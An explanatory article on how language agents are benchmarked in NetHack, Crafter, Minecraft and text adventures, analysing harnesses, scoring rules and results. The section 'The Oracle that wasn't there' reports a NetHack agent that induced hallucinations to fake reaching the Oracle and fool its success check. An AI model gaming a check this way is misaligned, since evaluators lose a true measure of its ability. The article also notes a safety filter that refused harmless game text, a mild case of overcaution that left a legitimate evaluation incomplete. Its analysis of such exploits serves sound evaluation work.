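# NetHack, Crafter, Minecraft and text adventures as tests of long-horizon planning in language agents

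## How a language model plays NetHack, Crafter, Minecraft and text adventures

NetHack, Crafter, Minecraft and text adventures are games in which a player explores an unfamiliar world, collects useful things and tries to stay alive, over anywhere from a hundred to many thousands of actions. Researchers use them to test language agents, which are language models run in a loop. The model reads a description of its situation, names an action, and then reads a description of the result. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as the model plus a harness, the ordinary code around the model that builds the prompts, processes the answers, keeps track of state and calls tools.

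These games appeal to researchers because they are long. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) combined six games into one benchmark, *BALROG*, and complained that existing tests of agents ended after a few dozen rounds of interaction, while many realistic tasks take far more. A good score in a long game may be evidence that a model can plan over a long horizon, meaning a long series of actions that depend on one another, but this depends on the game's rules and on what the harness does between the game and the model.

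### The games and their horizons

NetHack dates from 1987 and draws its dungeon in keyboard characters. The player's hero must descend through more than fifty levels, take the Amulet of Yendor from the bottom, carry it back up, get through five extremely hard final levels and offer the amulet to a god. Death is permanent, and the player then starts again at level one of a new dungeon. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) puts a successful expert game at tens of thousands of turns and an average successful game at hundreds of thousands. People often need years to win for the first time, even with the NetHack wiki, according to *MiniHack the Planet* (2021), which introduced a toolkit for building small practice tasks from parts of NetHack.

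Planning in NetHack is mostly about equipment. Küttler and colleagues give the example of Medusa, who lives on an island deep in the dungeon and whose gaze kills at once. The hero has to cross water to reach her. Water rusts armour and ruins scrolls, and a kraken may drown the swimmer. Grease on the armour stops both the rust and the kraken, a greased bag keeps scrolls dry, and a towel over the eyes or a mirror counters the gaze. The player must have found these things earlier and kept them. An agent that dies on the second level never faces this problem, so its score doesn't show whether it could have prepared for it.

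Facebook AI Research and several universities released the NetHack Learning Environment in 2020. It lets programs play the unmodified game using 93 actions. Experimenters rarely let a game run to its natural end. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) stopped each episode (one play of the game) after 5,000 steps, or earlier if 150 steps passed without progress.

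Minecraft is a three-dimensional world of blocks with no compulsory goal, though players usually count killing the Ender Dragon, a monster in a separate region, as finishing the game. A player who dies normally loses the items they were carrying and returns to a starting point, so an experimenter has to decide when an episode ends. Players have to plan a chain of tools. They use wood to make a crafting table and a first pickaxe, mine stone with that pickaxe, mine iron with stone tools, and mine diamonds with iron tools. Reaching the dragon also requires a trip through a second region for ingredients that help the player find the way. The game updates twenty times a second, so an agent that picks a key press or mouse movement at every update makes 72,000 choices an hour. An agent with a command such as "mine this block" makes far fewer. MineRL (2019) gave researchers access to the game and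 a large set of recorded human play, and MineDojo (2022) added videos, wiki pages and forum posts about it. Paglieri and colleagues left both out of BALROG because they require too much computing and rely on images.

Crafter is a small two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Hafner built it because Minecraft was slow to run and had no obvious measure of success (*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, 2021). The player has 22 achievements to unlock, from collecting wood to collecting a diamond, and must also eat, drink, sleep and fight off zombies. An episode ends when health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps. Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires a table, a furnace, wood, coal and iron. The furnace requires stone, and collecting stone requires a wooden pickaxe made at the table. Another achievement is to eat a grown plant, which requires planting a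 sapling and returning many hundreds of steps later. Human experts with several hours of practice ate a grown plant in 8 of 100 recorded games, collected a diamond in 12 and unlocked all 22 achievements in 5.

In a text adventure, the player types commands and reads what happens. TextWorld, which Microsoft Research published in 2018, generates such games on demand. BALROG uses three kinds of TextWorld game. Treasure Hunter hides an object among 20 rooms with locked doors, and Coin Collector puts a coin 20 steps away in a house of 40 rooms. In the Cooking Game, the player must find a recipe, gather up to five ingredients, cut each one as instructed and then cook it. Using the wrong cooking method loses the game. The printed prompt for the Cooking Game allows 80 steps. Jericho, which Microsoft released in 2019, connects agents to older adventures written for human players, such as *Zork*. A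 complete solution of *Zork* takes a few hundred commands, and the lamp that the player needs underground has a limited battery.

Paglieri and colleagues estimate that completing a game takes about 10 turns in BabyAI (a grid world with instructions such as fetching a key), 100 in TextWorld and the MiniHack tasks, 1,000 in Crafter, and 10,000 to 100,000 in NetHack. The same table lists long-term planning among the skills tested by NetHack and MiniHack, but not by Crafter or TextWorld, although Hafner designed Crafter partly as a test of long-term reasoning. The two views are closer than they seem, because the number of actions in an episode sets only an upper limit on how far ahead an agent must plan. Much of a thousand-step Crafter game consists of repeated drinking, eating and fighting, and one drink depends little on the last. In MiniHack's Boxoban puzzles, where the hero pushes boulders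 onto marked spots, a single wrong push can make the goal unreachable.

### One turn of the agent loop

Before the first move in Crafter, BALROG's harness sends the model a prompt listing the 17 permitted actions, each with a one-line description, and the 22 achievements. The first observation follows. In the example Paglieri and colleagues print, health, food, drink and energy are all 9 out of 9 and the inventory is empty. Grass is one step west, a tree is three steps north-west and a cow is three steps west. The character faces grass.

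That description came from a language wrapper, software that turns the game's internal state into text. Crafter itself outputs a small colour image of the cells around the character, nine across and seven down. The world is 64 cells by 64, so the player sees about 1.5 per cent of the map at a time.

In the example, the model replies that it will move west. The harness finds the matching action in its list and sends it to the game, which moves the character one cell. The wrapper then describes the new state, in which the cow is probably nearer, though cows wander at random. The harness adds the model's action and the new description to the conversation, and the model chooses again. Reaching and eating the cow takes several more passes through the loop and earns one of the game's 22 achievements.

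Even in this one step, the harness designers' choices can affect a score. For instance, the prompt states that an iron pickaxe needs a nearby table and furnace along with wood, coal and iron, so the model does not have to know or discover these requirements, although it is not told the quantities. If the model's reply is not on the list of allowed actions, for example because it is badly formatted, BALROG's harness reports the error and carries out a default action, such as doing nothing or stepping north.

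The history cannot grow without limit either. Paglieri and colleagues estimate that a single recorded game of NetHack can fill more than 700,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Their standard setting keeps the last 16 observations. For NetHack, it keeps only the messages and descriptions from past observations and drops old inventories and character statistics. Cupiał and colleagues keep five turns of interaction, with the two most recent observations. A Crafter agent that passed a lake forty moves ago no longer has the lake in its prompt, unless the harness includes a separate memory.

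In NetHack, one action often takes several replies from the model. To throw a dagger, the agent must give the throw command, then the dagger's inventory letter, then a direction, each in a separate pass through the loop. But a single "far east" command can move the hero across a whole room. Game turns and model decisions are therefore different units, and published step counts do not always use the same one.

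### Procedural generation

NetHack, Crafter and TextWorld use procedural generation, in which an algorithm builds each world from a random seed, a number that fixes every chance outcome in the construction. A new seed gives a new map with new contents. Researchers use this to stop agents from succeeding by memorization.

The worry came from older Atari games, which run almost identically every time. Go-Explore, for a time the best method on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, exploited this by memorising sequences of actions that led back to places it had already reached. Such sequences don't help when the dungeon changes every game. Küttler and colleagues measured the effect by using reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to train agents from scratch on limited sets of NetHack seeds, then testing them on 100 unseen seeds. Agents trained on few seeds did well on the familiar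 dungeons and poorly on the new ones. The gap was small only with at least 1,000 training seeds.

Language models raise a different problem because their training data includes much of the internet. Players have documented NetHack's roughly 450 items and 580 kinds of monster in a large wiki and many collections of "spoilers". Küttler and colleagues observe that this advice is general because every dungeon differs. It explains how creatures behave rather than which route to take, so it remains just as useful when a new seed makes memorised routes useless. Two models can therefore get different NetHack scores because one learned more from the wiki, even though fresh seeds guard against leaked test answers, as Paglieri and colleagues point out.

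Crafter depends less on this kind of learning. Hafner deliberately gave it a few simple rules, in contrast to the many facts a NetHack player needs, and BALROG's prompt states most of Crafter's rules. *Zork* is at the other extreme. Its map and puzzles stay the same in every game, and players published complete solutions long ago, so a model could in principle recite one.

### Five explanations of a low score

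An agent that dies early in NetHack may have planned badly, but it may also have misread the map, entered the wrong commands, lost track of earlier events or not known the rules. Each of these failures leads to recognisable kinds of death.

Starvation is the clearest failure of planning. The hero searches the upper levels for thousands of turns and runs out of food. Each search is sensible on its own, but the agent hasn't planned its food for the whole trip. Cupiał and colleagues note the same risk in a MiniHack task that opens with a large maze, where a hero who explores for too long starves before the real quest begins.

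Agents can get surrounded when they misread positions. In a fight against several monsters, the safe place is a corridor, where only one or two can attack at once. To find it, an agent must read positions correctly from a description or a grid of characters. Paglieri and colleagues saw their agents frequently end up cornered. An agent may know that corridors are safer and still back into the wrong part of the room because it has misjudged where the walls are.

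In NetHack, an agent can choose the right action and still die because it enters the command incorrectly. For example, it may decide to zap a wand at the monster in front of it, but give a malformed answer when the game prompts it to choose an item. The harness then substitutes its default. After two or three such attempts, the agent goes back to fighting by hand and loses. Its score is the same as if it had never thought of using the wand.

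Missing memory might explain a death by food poisoning. The hero kills an animal, leaves to explore, returns a few hundred turns later and eats the corpse, which has rotted. The prompt includes only the last 16 observations, so it no longer shows when the animal died.

Some of the shortest games result from ignorance of the rules. Climbing the stairs on level one takes the hero out of the dungeon and ends the game. When Paglieri and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model, what happens when the hero climbs them, it answered wrongly, and it made the same mistake in play. But GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from the same year, often died from eating rotten food even though it correctly described the food as very dangerous when asked. Paglieri and colleagues call this a knowing-doing gap.

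The hero's poisoning could therefore result from a failure of memory, a lack of knowledge or that gap, and the game log records only that the hero ate the corpse. To find out which, a researcher has to change one thing and play again, for example by printing the corpse's age in the observation and checking whether the same model still has the hero eat it.

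## How BALROG scores play and what models have scored

BALROG gives each model a score from 0 to 100, averaged across six games: BabyAI, Crafter, TextWorld, Baba Is AI, MiniHack and NetHack. When the benchmark came out in 2024, the best model averaged about 33. Most of that came from games that require little long-term planning, and almost none from NetHack. Judging a model's planning therefore requires looking at its score in each game.

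Baba Is AI is a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing word blocks around the map. In one puzzle, the player breaks up the sentence "wall is stop" to get past a wall, then spells out "door is win" and walks to the door.

### The test protocol

Paglieri and colleagues tested the models zero-shot, meaning each model read the rules and the list of actions but saw no examples of good play. They didn't adapt their general prompts to any particular model, and they kept the history at 16 observations. When the harness replaces an invalid action with a default one, it logs the invalid action, so researchers can count how many of an agent's moves were defaults.

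Twelve models from 2024 played all six games in text. Seven of them played again with images added, which made several play worse. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before it answers, played only NetHack because running it on all six games would have cost too much.

The table lists each game's scoring rule, the number of games Paglieri and colleagues describe for each model, and the text-only results of the two leading models.

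| Game | Score for one game | Games per model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BabyAI | pass or fail | 125 | 68.00 ± 6.60 | 77.60 ± 3.73 |
| Crafter | share of 22 achievements | 10 | 32.73 ± 3.20 | 33.10 ± 2.32 |
| TextWorld | share of subtasks | 60 | 42.06 ± 5.41 | 39.31 ± 5.24 |
| Baba Is AI | pass or fail | 200 | 37.50 ± 4.42 | 33.66 ± 3.30 |
| MiniHack | pass or fail | 40 | 15.00 ± 5.65 | 10.00 ± 4.74 |
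| NetHack | progression score | 5 | 0.58 ± 0.52 | 0.37 ± 0.37 |
| Average | | | 32.64 ± 1.93 | 32.34 ± 1.49 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard errors, which estimate how much an average would typically change if the same model played a new set of games. In a pass-or-fail game, the standard error depends only on the success rate and the number of games, so the number of games can be calculated from the other two. GPT-4o's standard error in BabyAI fits the 125 games described. Claude's fits about 50, and its standard error in Baba Is AI fits 120 games rather than 200, so Claude probably played fewer games than the appendix states.

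The appendix also says that GPT-4o leads in TextWorld and that only GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved any MiniHack task, but the tables show Claude ahead in both games. The tables are the safer source because their scores match the published averages.

The public leaderboard has looser rules than this protocol. A team can submit a new model in the standard harness or an "agentic strategy", such as a better way of prompting an existing model. Teams may also change the length of the history. Two entries that use the same model can therefore get different scores. Paglieri and colleagues update the leaderboard every Monday and mark the entries they have reproduced themselves.

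### Pass marks and achievements

In BabyAI, Baba Is AI and MiniHack, an agent gets 100 for finishing a task and 0 for anything less. A zero doesn't show how close the agent came. In a MiniHack quest, an agent that crosses the lava and dies one step from the stairs scores the same as one that never leaves the first room. TextWorld gives partial credit for completed subtasks.

Crafter gives equal credit for each of its 22 achievements, so Claude's 32.73 per cent works out at 7.2 achievements per game. An agent can get seven without making a tool, by collecting wood, placing a table, eating a cow, drinking, collecting a sapling, planting it, and sleeping until it wakes up. The agents in BALROG did craft some items and win some fights, so they didn't follow exactly this path. But a score of about 32 per cent does not require the long chain from wooden pickaxe to iron pickaxe to diamond, and that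 chain is the main reason to use Crafter as a test of planning.

Hafner's original Crafter score works differently. It starts with the percentage of games in which the agent unlocked each achievement, then combines the 22 percentages with a geometric mean, in which a few very low values pull down the result far more than they would in an ordinary average. If s is the success rate for one achievement in per cent, the formula is:

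score = exp(average of ln(1 + s) over the 22 achievements) − 1

An agent that unlocks the same seven achievements in every game, and no others, would score 31.8 on BALROG's scale but only 3.3 under Hafner's formula, because its success rate on the other fifteen is zero. An agent that unlocks each achievement in 31.8 per cent of its games would score 31.8 on both. Hafner chose this formula so that occasionally unlocking a difficult achievement raises the score more than becoming slightly more reliable at an easy one.

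Human experts scored 50.5 on Hafner's scale, which isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 33.10 on BALROG's. Hafner also reported that the experts earned an average reward of about 14 points a game, with one point for each achievement and small adjustments for health gained or lost. That suggests they would score around 65 on BALROG's scale, about twice the score of the best models of 2024.

### The NetHack progression score

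NetHack has its own points system, but Paglieri and colleagues rejected it because points are a poor guide to whether a player is winning. People have won with a few hundred thousand points and with several million. Cupiał and colleagues add that experts can win while deliberately keeping their points low.

BALROG's replacement uses records of games played by people. For each dungeon level, Paglieri and colleagues calculated how often players who got that far went on to win. They did the same for each experience level, a rank that rises as the hero kills monsters. The formula takes the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level the agent reached, looks up the winning chance for each, and keeps the larger:

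progression = max(chance of winning at that dungeon level, chance of winning at that experience level)

The starting levels count as 0 and winning the game counts as 100.

The score differs greatly from the percentage of the dungeon explored. In the best single game that Paglieri and colleagues describe, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached dungeon level 3 and experience level 4 with the help of images. Its average score over five games was 0.48, with a standard error of 0.48. Because no score is below zero, the average and standard error can be equal only if one game scored above zero and the other four scored zero, so the best game must have scored about 2.4. Reaching the third of more than fifty levels earns about 2.4 points because most people who get that far still lose.

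The formula overrates agents that descend without preparing, because it gives them the winning chances of human players who had mostly prepared. For example, one hero might reach dungeon level 10 after thousands of turns fighting on the upper levels and finding decent armour, while another runs straight for every staircase and arrives with its starting equipment. Both get the same score unless the fighter's experience level has a higher value than dungeon level 10 does. The runner's real chance of winning is close to zero, and one strong monster will probably end its game.

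Even if the agent never finds the stairs, a trapdoor can drop the hero several levels at once, and the score rises just as it would after a careful descent. Each level down in the Gnomish Mines, a side branch of the dungeon, also counts as a deeper dungeon level, even though the Mines are a dead end and the hero has to climb back out to go on towards the Amulet.

BALROG's prompt instructs the agent to get as far as possible and to look for the stairs down, which encourages diving, although the prompt doesn't mention the scoring formula. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that can search a complete log of their own play, uses a more careful prompt. It instructs the agent to descend when prepared and states that survival, experience and equipment matter as well as depth.

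Many models earn their scores without diving. Cupiał and colleagues ran 14 models on NetHack in 2026 and published each one's average depth beside its progression score. When Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B had to choose every command itself, it reached an average depth of only 1.05, or about three levels of descent in total over 64 games. Yet it scored 1.45. Since the first level counts as zero, nearly all of this must come from experience levels, which it gained by killing monsters near the entrance. The largest Qwen 3.5 model in the study, from Alibaba, reached an average depth of 1.59 but scored slightly less, 1.31.

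At these low values, the progression score largely measures whether the hero wins its first few fights. Diving becomes a bigger concern at higher scores, where one lucky descent can outweigh everything else the agent did. Readers can tell whether a score came from fighting or diving only if the researchers also publish the dungeon level and the experience level.

### The Oracle that wasn't there

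*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the researchers who built them. One describes an earlier NetHack agent that sought out drug-induced hallucinations in the game to feign success on a test.

Klissarov and colleagues published Motif, an agent that plays NetHack, in 2024. A language model compared pairs of messages from the game and picked the better one, and the researchers turned these preferences into rewards. A separate neural network, not a language model, then learned to play by trial and error. One of its tasks was to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. The program that judged success checked whether the Oracle's symbol appeared on a square next to the hero.

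In NetHack, a hallucinating hero sees each monster as a random creature. The agent learned to make its hero hallucinate and then stay close to monsters until one looked like the Oracle. The check detected the right symbol in the right place and recorded a success, although the hero had never gone near the real Oracle.

This is a failure of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the ability it is supposed to measure. The task was meant to test whether an agent could survive a descent of several levels and find a particular place, but the check tested for a symbol on the screen. That symbol is normally good evidence that the agent reached the place, unless the agent can produce it another way.

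The same trick would not work on BALROG, because its progression score does not depend on what the monsters look like. Motif's network also practised the Oracle task repeatedly and was rewarded each time the trick worked, whereas BALROG's models play zero-shot and are not shown their scores, so they have had no chance to learn what raises them. That protection disappears if someone trains a model on the progression score or keeps adjusting a harness until its leaderboard result improves. Diving would be an obvious strategy for either process to find. The paper by Dharna and colleagues collects individual cases, so it is evidence that such exploits happen, but not of how often.

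### What the 2024 average was made of

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average is simple to reconstruct:

(68.00 + 32.73 + 42.06 + 37.50 + 15.00 + 0.58) / 6 = 32.6

NetHack adds only about 0.1 points to Claude's average. A model that got full marks in the other five games but never left the first floor of NetHack's dungeon would still average 83.

The games that need planning generally contribute little to a model's BALROG score. BabyAI, Crafter and TextWorld, which Paglieri and colleagues don't count as tests of long-term planning, supplied 73 per cent of Claude's total. A model could raise its average substantially by following instructions better in BabyAI and collecting more food and wood in Crafter.

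The 0.58 for NetHack is inferred. It is the only value in the published range of NetHack results that fits Claude Sonnet's overall average, and it also fits the remark by Paglieri and colleagues that o1-preview did nearly three times as well. The same arithmetic gives Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, a NetHack score of 1.16, twice Sonnet's, although Haiku's overall average was 13 points lower. Haiku may have played NetHack better, but each model played only five games, so luck is at least as good an explanation.

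GPT-4o's NetHack result is based on even less evidence. It scored 0.37 with a standard error of 0.37, so one game out of five must account for the whole score.

MiniHack's 40 games per model are also too few to show that Claude is better than GPT-4o. Claude succeeded in 6 games (15 per cent) and GPT-4o in 4 (10 per cent), a gap of 5 points with a standard error of about 7. For a 5-point gap to be twice its standard error, each model would need to play about 350 games.

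That calculation treats all 40 games as equally difficult, but no model solved any quest or Boxoban boulder puzzle. All the successes came from the mazes and corridors, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller, but it would still be too large to show which model was better. The two models' overall averages differ by 0.3 points, with a standard error of 2.4, which is even weaker evidence that one is better.

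The TextWorld scores of zero for both Gemini 1.5 models don't measure playing ability. Google's API kept refusing to respond because a safety filter classed the game text as unsafe, although it contained nothing dangerous. Paglieri and colleagues couldn't complete the evaluation, so they entered 0 for both models. The table shows these scores as 0.00 ± 0.00, which makes them look like measurements with no uncertainty.

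Leaving out TextWorld for every model raises Gemini 1.5 Pro's average from 21.0 to 25.2. It also changes the top of the ranking:

| Model | Average of six games | Average without TextWorld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.6 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o | 32.3 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.9 | 30.5 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 27.3 | 30.5 |

Claude and GPT-4o led Meta's two freely downloadable Llama models entirely because of one game. The four models were level in the other five.

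### NetHack scores from o1-preview to GPT-6 Astra

The results above are now out of date, but they give a baseline for NetHack, where the best average score in 2024 was o1-preview's 1.57, with a standard error of 0.40.

Paglieri and colleagues credited o1-preview's lead to its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. They argued that a model that answers at once can do only limited computation for each move, and that this put some of BALROG's problems out of its reach. The argument is plausible for planning problems. But o1-mini, a smaller model that reasons in the same way, scored 0.36, about the same as GPT-4o, according to the benchmark's documentation page *NetHack Learning Environment*. Writing out its reasoning was evidently not enough by itself. A larger model also knows more about NetHack, which could explain o1-preview's lead just as well.

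For a while, newer models barely improved on this. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, averaged 1.78 when Cupiał and colleagues had it choose every command itself. Their estimate, from 32 games with a standard error of 0.13, is much more precise than the earlier ones. GPT-5 left the first level in about a third of its games, reached the fourth level in one, and never reached the sixth.

The comparison with o1-preview is only approximate. A shorter history and a limit of 5,000 steps put GPT-5 at a disadvantage, but it always played a Valkyrie, a strong fighter and one of the easier characters to keep alive. Given these differences in setup, the 0.2-point gap between the two models is too small to interpret.

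Samples remain small because playing NetHack this way is expensive. One GPT-5 game used nearly 14 million tokens and cost about $50. Cupiał and colleagues ran 64 games for each of the other 13 models but only 32 for GPT-5 because of the price. At that rate, testing one model on 350 games would cost more than $17,000.

The newest results are far higher. Fox and colleagues report that the best NetHack game released with the leaderboard scored 20.61. It was one of five independent games played by GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began rolling out in September 2026. The score of 20.61 is more than eight times that of Gemini's best game in 2024.

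Fox and colleagues give the score for Astra's best game but not its average. The average would be 4.1 if the other four games scored zero and 20.6 if they all matched the best one. Even the lower figure is more than double GPT-5's 1.78.

Astra therefore probably plays NetHack better than the older models. But one lucky fall through a trapdoor could have produced most of the score, because the progression formula would count it in full. The averages of the other four games, or Astra's experience level in its best game, would help rule this out.

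Best scores also depend on how many games are played, because more games give more chances of an exceptional one. Glyphbox, a NetHack harness with commands for pathfinding and automatic exploration, scored 12.56 with GPT-5.2 in the best of 37 games. Astra beat that score with five games, so the number of games can't explain its lead over Glyphbox.

Fox and colleagues scored higher still with GPT-5.6 and a harness that lets the model write and run code. The best of ten first games scored 25.66. That score reflects the harness as much as the model, so it does not belong in the same series as o1-preview's 1.57. The standard BALROG configuration gives the agent 16 observations and no tools.

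Scoring 20.61 in every NetHack game would add about 3.3 points to Claude's 2024 BALROG average. Solving one more BabyAI task in five would add as much. The overall average would therefore change little even after what may be the largest improvement in long-horizon play since the benchmark began.

### What the agents were doing

Paglieri and colleagues also read records of the 2024 games to see why the agents failed. They describe common patterns and give examples but mostly don't count how often each occurred, so their observations are useful mainly as suggestions about what to test.

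Spatial reasoning was one weak point. In BabyAI, the agents could often walk to an object but had trouble putting one object down next to another. The language wrapper describes objects' positions in words, for instance that a blue box is three steps to the right, so the agents' difficulty was in working out where to stand and which way to face. This is better evidence of a reasoning problem than the NetHack deaths in which monsters cornered the hero, because in those the agent may have misread the map.

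The agents also made little use of what they could have learned about their worlds. In the MiniHack quests, they failed to use a wand of cold to freeze the lava or a ring of levitation to float over it. In Crafter, they didn't build shelters against the monsters that come at night. A shelter earns no achievement and helps the score only later, by keeping the character alive, so an agent that treats its list of achievements as instructions has little reason to build one.

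Paglieri and colleagues cite the near-zero scores in MiniHack and NetHack as evidence of poor long-term planning. This is the weakest part of their interpretation. Both games require planning, but an agent can fail at them for many other reasons, and most of the NetHack games ended before a long plan could have mattered. The complete failure on Boxoban is better evidence, since a single careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable.

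Agents also seemed to explore poorly. In TextWorld's Coin Collector, they wandered, returned to rooms they had already searched and missed whole parts of the house. GPT-4o found the coin once in 20 attempts. Paglieri and colleagues compare this behavior with a methodical search, in which the player follows each route to its end before turning back and keeps track of the rooms visited.

The harness makes a methodical search very hard, so this isn't necessarily bad planning. The shortest route to the coin takes 20 steps, but the prompt holds only the last 16 observations. Even an agent that walked straight to the coin would no longer have its starting room in the prompt when it arrived, and one that explored a few dead ends first would have no record of most of the rooms it had searched.

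## Text-adventure benchmarks and what hints change

Coin Collector prints a description of each room and its exits, and a human player gets the same words, so an agent can't fail by misreading a picture. Text adventures need no language wrapper, which rules out one of the main alternative explanations for a low score. According to Jordan (2025), the remaining difficulties are that the player sees only part of the world, has a very large choice of commands, and must explore and use common sense.

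*Zork I*, which Infocom published in 1980, is the best-known example. The player collects treasures from an underground empire and puts them in a trophy case. *Low Impact Fruit*, a 2026 blog post about language models and Zork, points out that the player can't carry everything at once, so each trip requires deciding what to bring. The puzzles also require steps in a certain order. To operate the dam, the player has to press a button in the Maintenance Room, find a wrench, and then turn a bolt on the control panel. An agent that finds the wrench but never presses the button can't operate the dam.

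### Generated games

TextWorld builds each game from a random seed, so nobody has written a walkthrough for it. To make BALROG's versions hard, Paglieri and colleagues set Treasure Hunter to the highest difficulty and discarded any game that a perfect player could finish in 20 steps or fewer, spread the Cooking Game over 13 rooms, and allowed distractor rooms in Coin Collector. GPT-4o found the coin once in 20 attempts, but the paper gives no step limit for the two search games, so it isn't clear how long an agent could explore.

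Claude 3.5 Sonnet led BALROG's TextWorld games with 42 per cent, but it scored 95.5 per cent on the TextWorld games in *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). *TALES* used ten cooking games, ranging from one room, one ingredient and 7 moves to 12 rooms, three ingredients and 44 moves. None involved searching for a coin or treasure, and the model's context grew during play, whereas BALROG limited it to 16 observations. Easier games and a longer history could each explain a large part of the difference, so a TextWorld score is hard to interpret without the settings.

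### Games written for people

TALES contains 122 games from five collections: TextWorld, TextWorldExpress (a faster version that is stricter about the wording of commands), ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (primary-school science tasks) and Jericho. Algorithms or templates produce the tasks in the first four, while Jericho's 54 games are adventures that people wrote to entertain human players. Cui and colleagues gave the models a prompt of a few sentences with no rules or strategy, and stopped each game after 100 steps.

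A later results table from Microsoft, which maintains TALES, adds newer models, including OpenAI's o3 from 2025. These are the average scores in per cent:

| Collection | Games | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3 (medium effort) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextWorld | 10 | 83.6 | 95.5 | 100.0 |
| TextWorldExpress | 16 | 80.6 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
| ALFWorld | 12 | 56.7 | 75.0 | 88.3 |
| ScienceWorld | 30 | 61.4 | 82.3 | 93.0 |
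| Jericho | 54 | 5.6 | 9.6 | 15.7 |

The step limit exaggerates the drop in the last row. Some Jericho games take more than 500 steps, and even a perfect walkthrough would collect only 57 per cent of the points in the first 100 steps. o3 got about 28 per cent of that maximum, still far below its 93 per cent in ScienceWorld, where solutions are also fairly long, averaging 42 steps.

Length is therefore only part of the difficulty. A cooking game gives the agent a recipe to carry out, whereas most of an adventure game is working out what to do, because the writer has hidden it. Jericho's games also vary far more in style than cooking games, from an office worker's morning to Lovecraftian horror, so a trick learned in one is little help in the next.

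Agents can still have trouble with commands in text environments. ALFWorld responds to any failed command with "Nothing happens", whether the agent misspelled something or tried something impossible. The agent can hold only one object at a time, but Cui and colleagues found that even the best agents failed to work this out. They would pick up something of marginal use, then repeatedly try to pick up the object they needed. A person might well be stuck for a while too, since the message doesn't explain why the command failed.

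### TextQuests with and without hints

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) is a longer test built from 25 Infocom games, including the three *Zork* games and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. A person can spend more than 30 hours on one game. The agent gets 500 steps and sees the complete history of the game in its prompt. That history can exceed 100,000 tokens. At each step the model writes a short explanation and one command, and the harness adds both to the history. The harness provides no map, notepad or other tool.

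The benchmark saves the game after every command and lets the agent return to any earlier step, much as Infocom's customers did with saved games. Phan and colleagues found that this feature added more than ten points to the progress of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. It also makes the games less demanding as tests of planning. An agent that wastes an item it will need 200 moves later can undo the mistake if it realises what went wrong, whereas a NetHack player has to avoid the mistake.

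For each game, Phan and colleagues marked the puzzles and events a player must get through to finish the story, and scored the agent by the highest percentage of these checkpoints it had completed at any point. They then averaged the scores across the 25 games. They preferred this to Infocom's own points because those also reward exploration, and in games such as *Moonmist* a player can finish without coming close to the maximum.

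Each model played every game twice, once without hints and once with the full InvisiClues in its prompt. These are Infocom's official hint booklets, which answer questions about each puzzle in increasingly explicit stages. Both runs included the text of the leaflets and other items that came in the original boxes, because some puzzles can't be solved without them.

The table lists 14 of the 22 models. The scores date from August 2025, when GPT-5 was new. No model finished a game without hints, so the fourth column counts only games finished with them. The last column shows how much of the gap between the model's unaided score and 100 per cent the hints removed:

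share removed = (score with hints − score without) / (100 − score without)

| Model | No hints (%) | With hints (%) | Games finished with hints | Share of gap removed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 70.0 | 5 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9 | 68.0 | 4 | 52 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2 | 61.4 | 3 | 44 |
| o3 | 30.9 | 60.4 | 3 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.4 | 60.5 | 4 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.7 | 57.2 | 2 | 43 |
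| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2 | 60.6 | 3 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8 | 37.5 | 0 | 19 |
| Grok 3 mini | 22.4 | 32.2 | 0 | 13 |
| Grok 3 | 18.9 | 41.9 | 2 | 28 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.9 | 42.1 | 1 | 31 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2 | 23.8 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 12.3 | 13.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.8 | 7.7 | 0 | 3 |

The other eight models scored between 9 and 16 per cent without hints and between 16 and 32 per cent with them.

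### What the hints supply

For the strongest models, hints closed about half of the gap. GPT-5 could evidently type commands, navigate and keep going for hundreds of steps well enough to pass many more checkpoints once it had the hint booklet. Much of its failure without hints therefore came from not knowing what a puzzle required.

The InvisiClues for Zork's dam amount to a short plan. From them, the player learns to activate the panel with the buttons in the Maintenance Room and then turn the bolt with the wrench. A good player without the booklet would reach the same plan by experimenting with the buttons, noticing the green light on the panel and connecting the two. So some of the 32 points that GPT-5 gained with the booklet reflect planning and exploration it no longer had to do, and TextQuests can't separate this from the benefit of learning plain facts about the game.

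GPT-5 still missed 30 per cent of the checkpoints when given hints, partly because it ran out of time. When Phan and colleagues let it play on to 800 steps, its score with hints rose from 70.0 to 74.7. They describe the gains from longer play as minimal, which is fair for GPT-5 but less so for GPT-5 mini, whose score without hints rose by a third, from 15.9 to 21.1. Some of the remaining gap may come from hints that are too cryptic to help.

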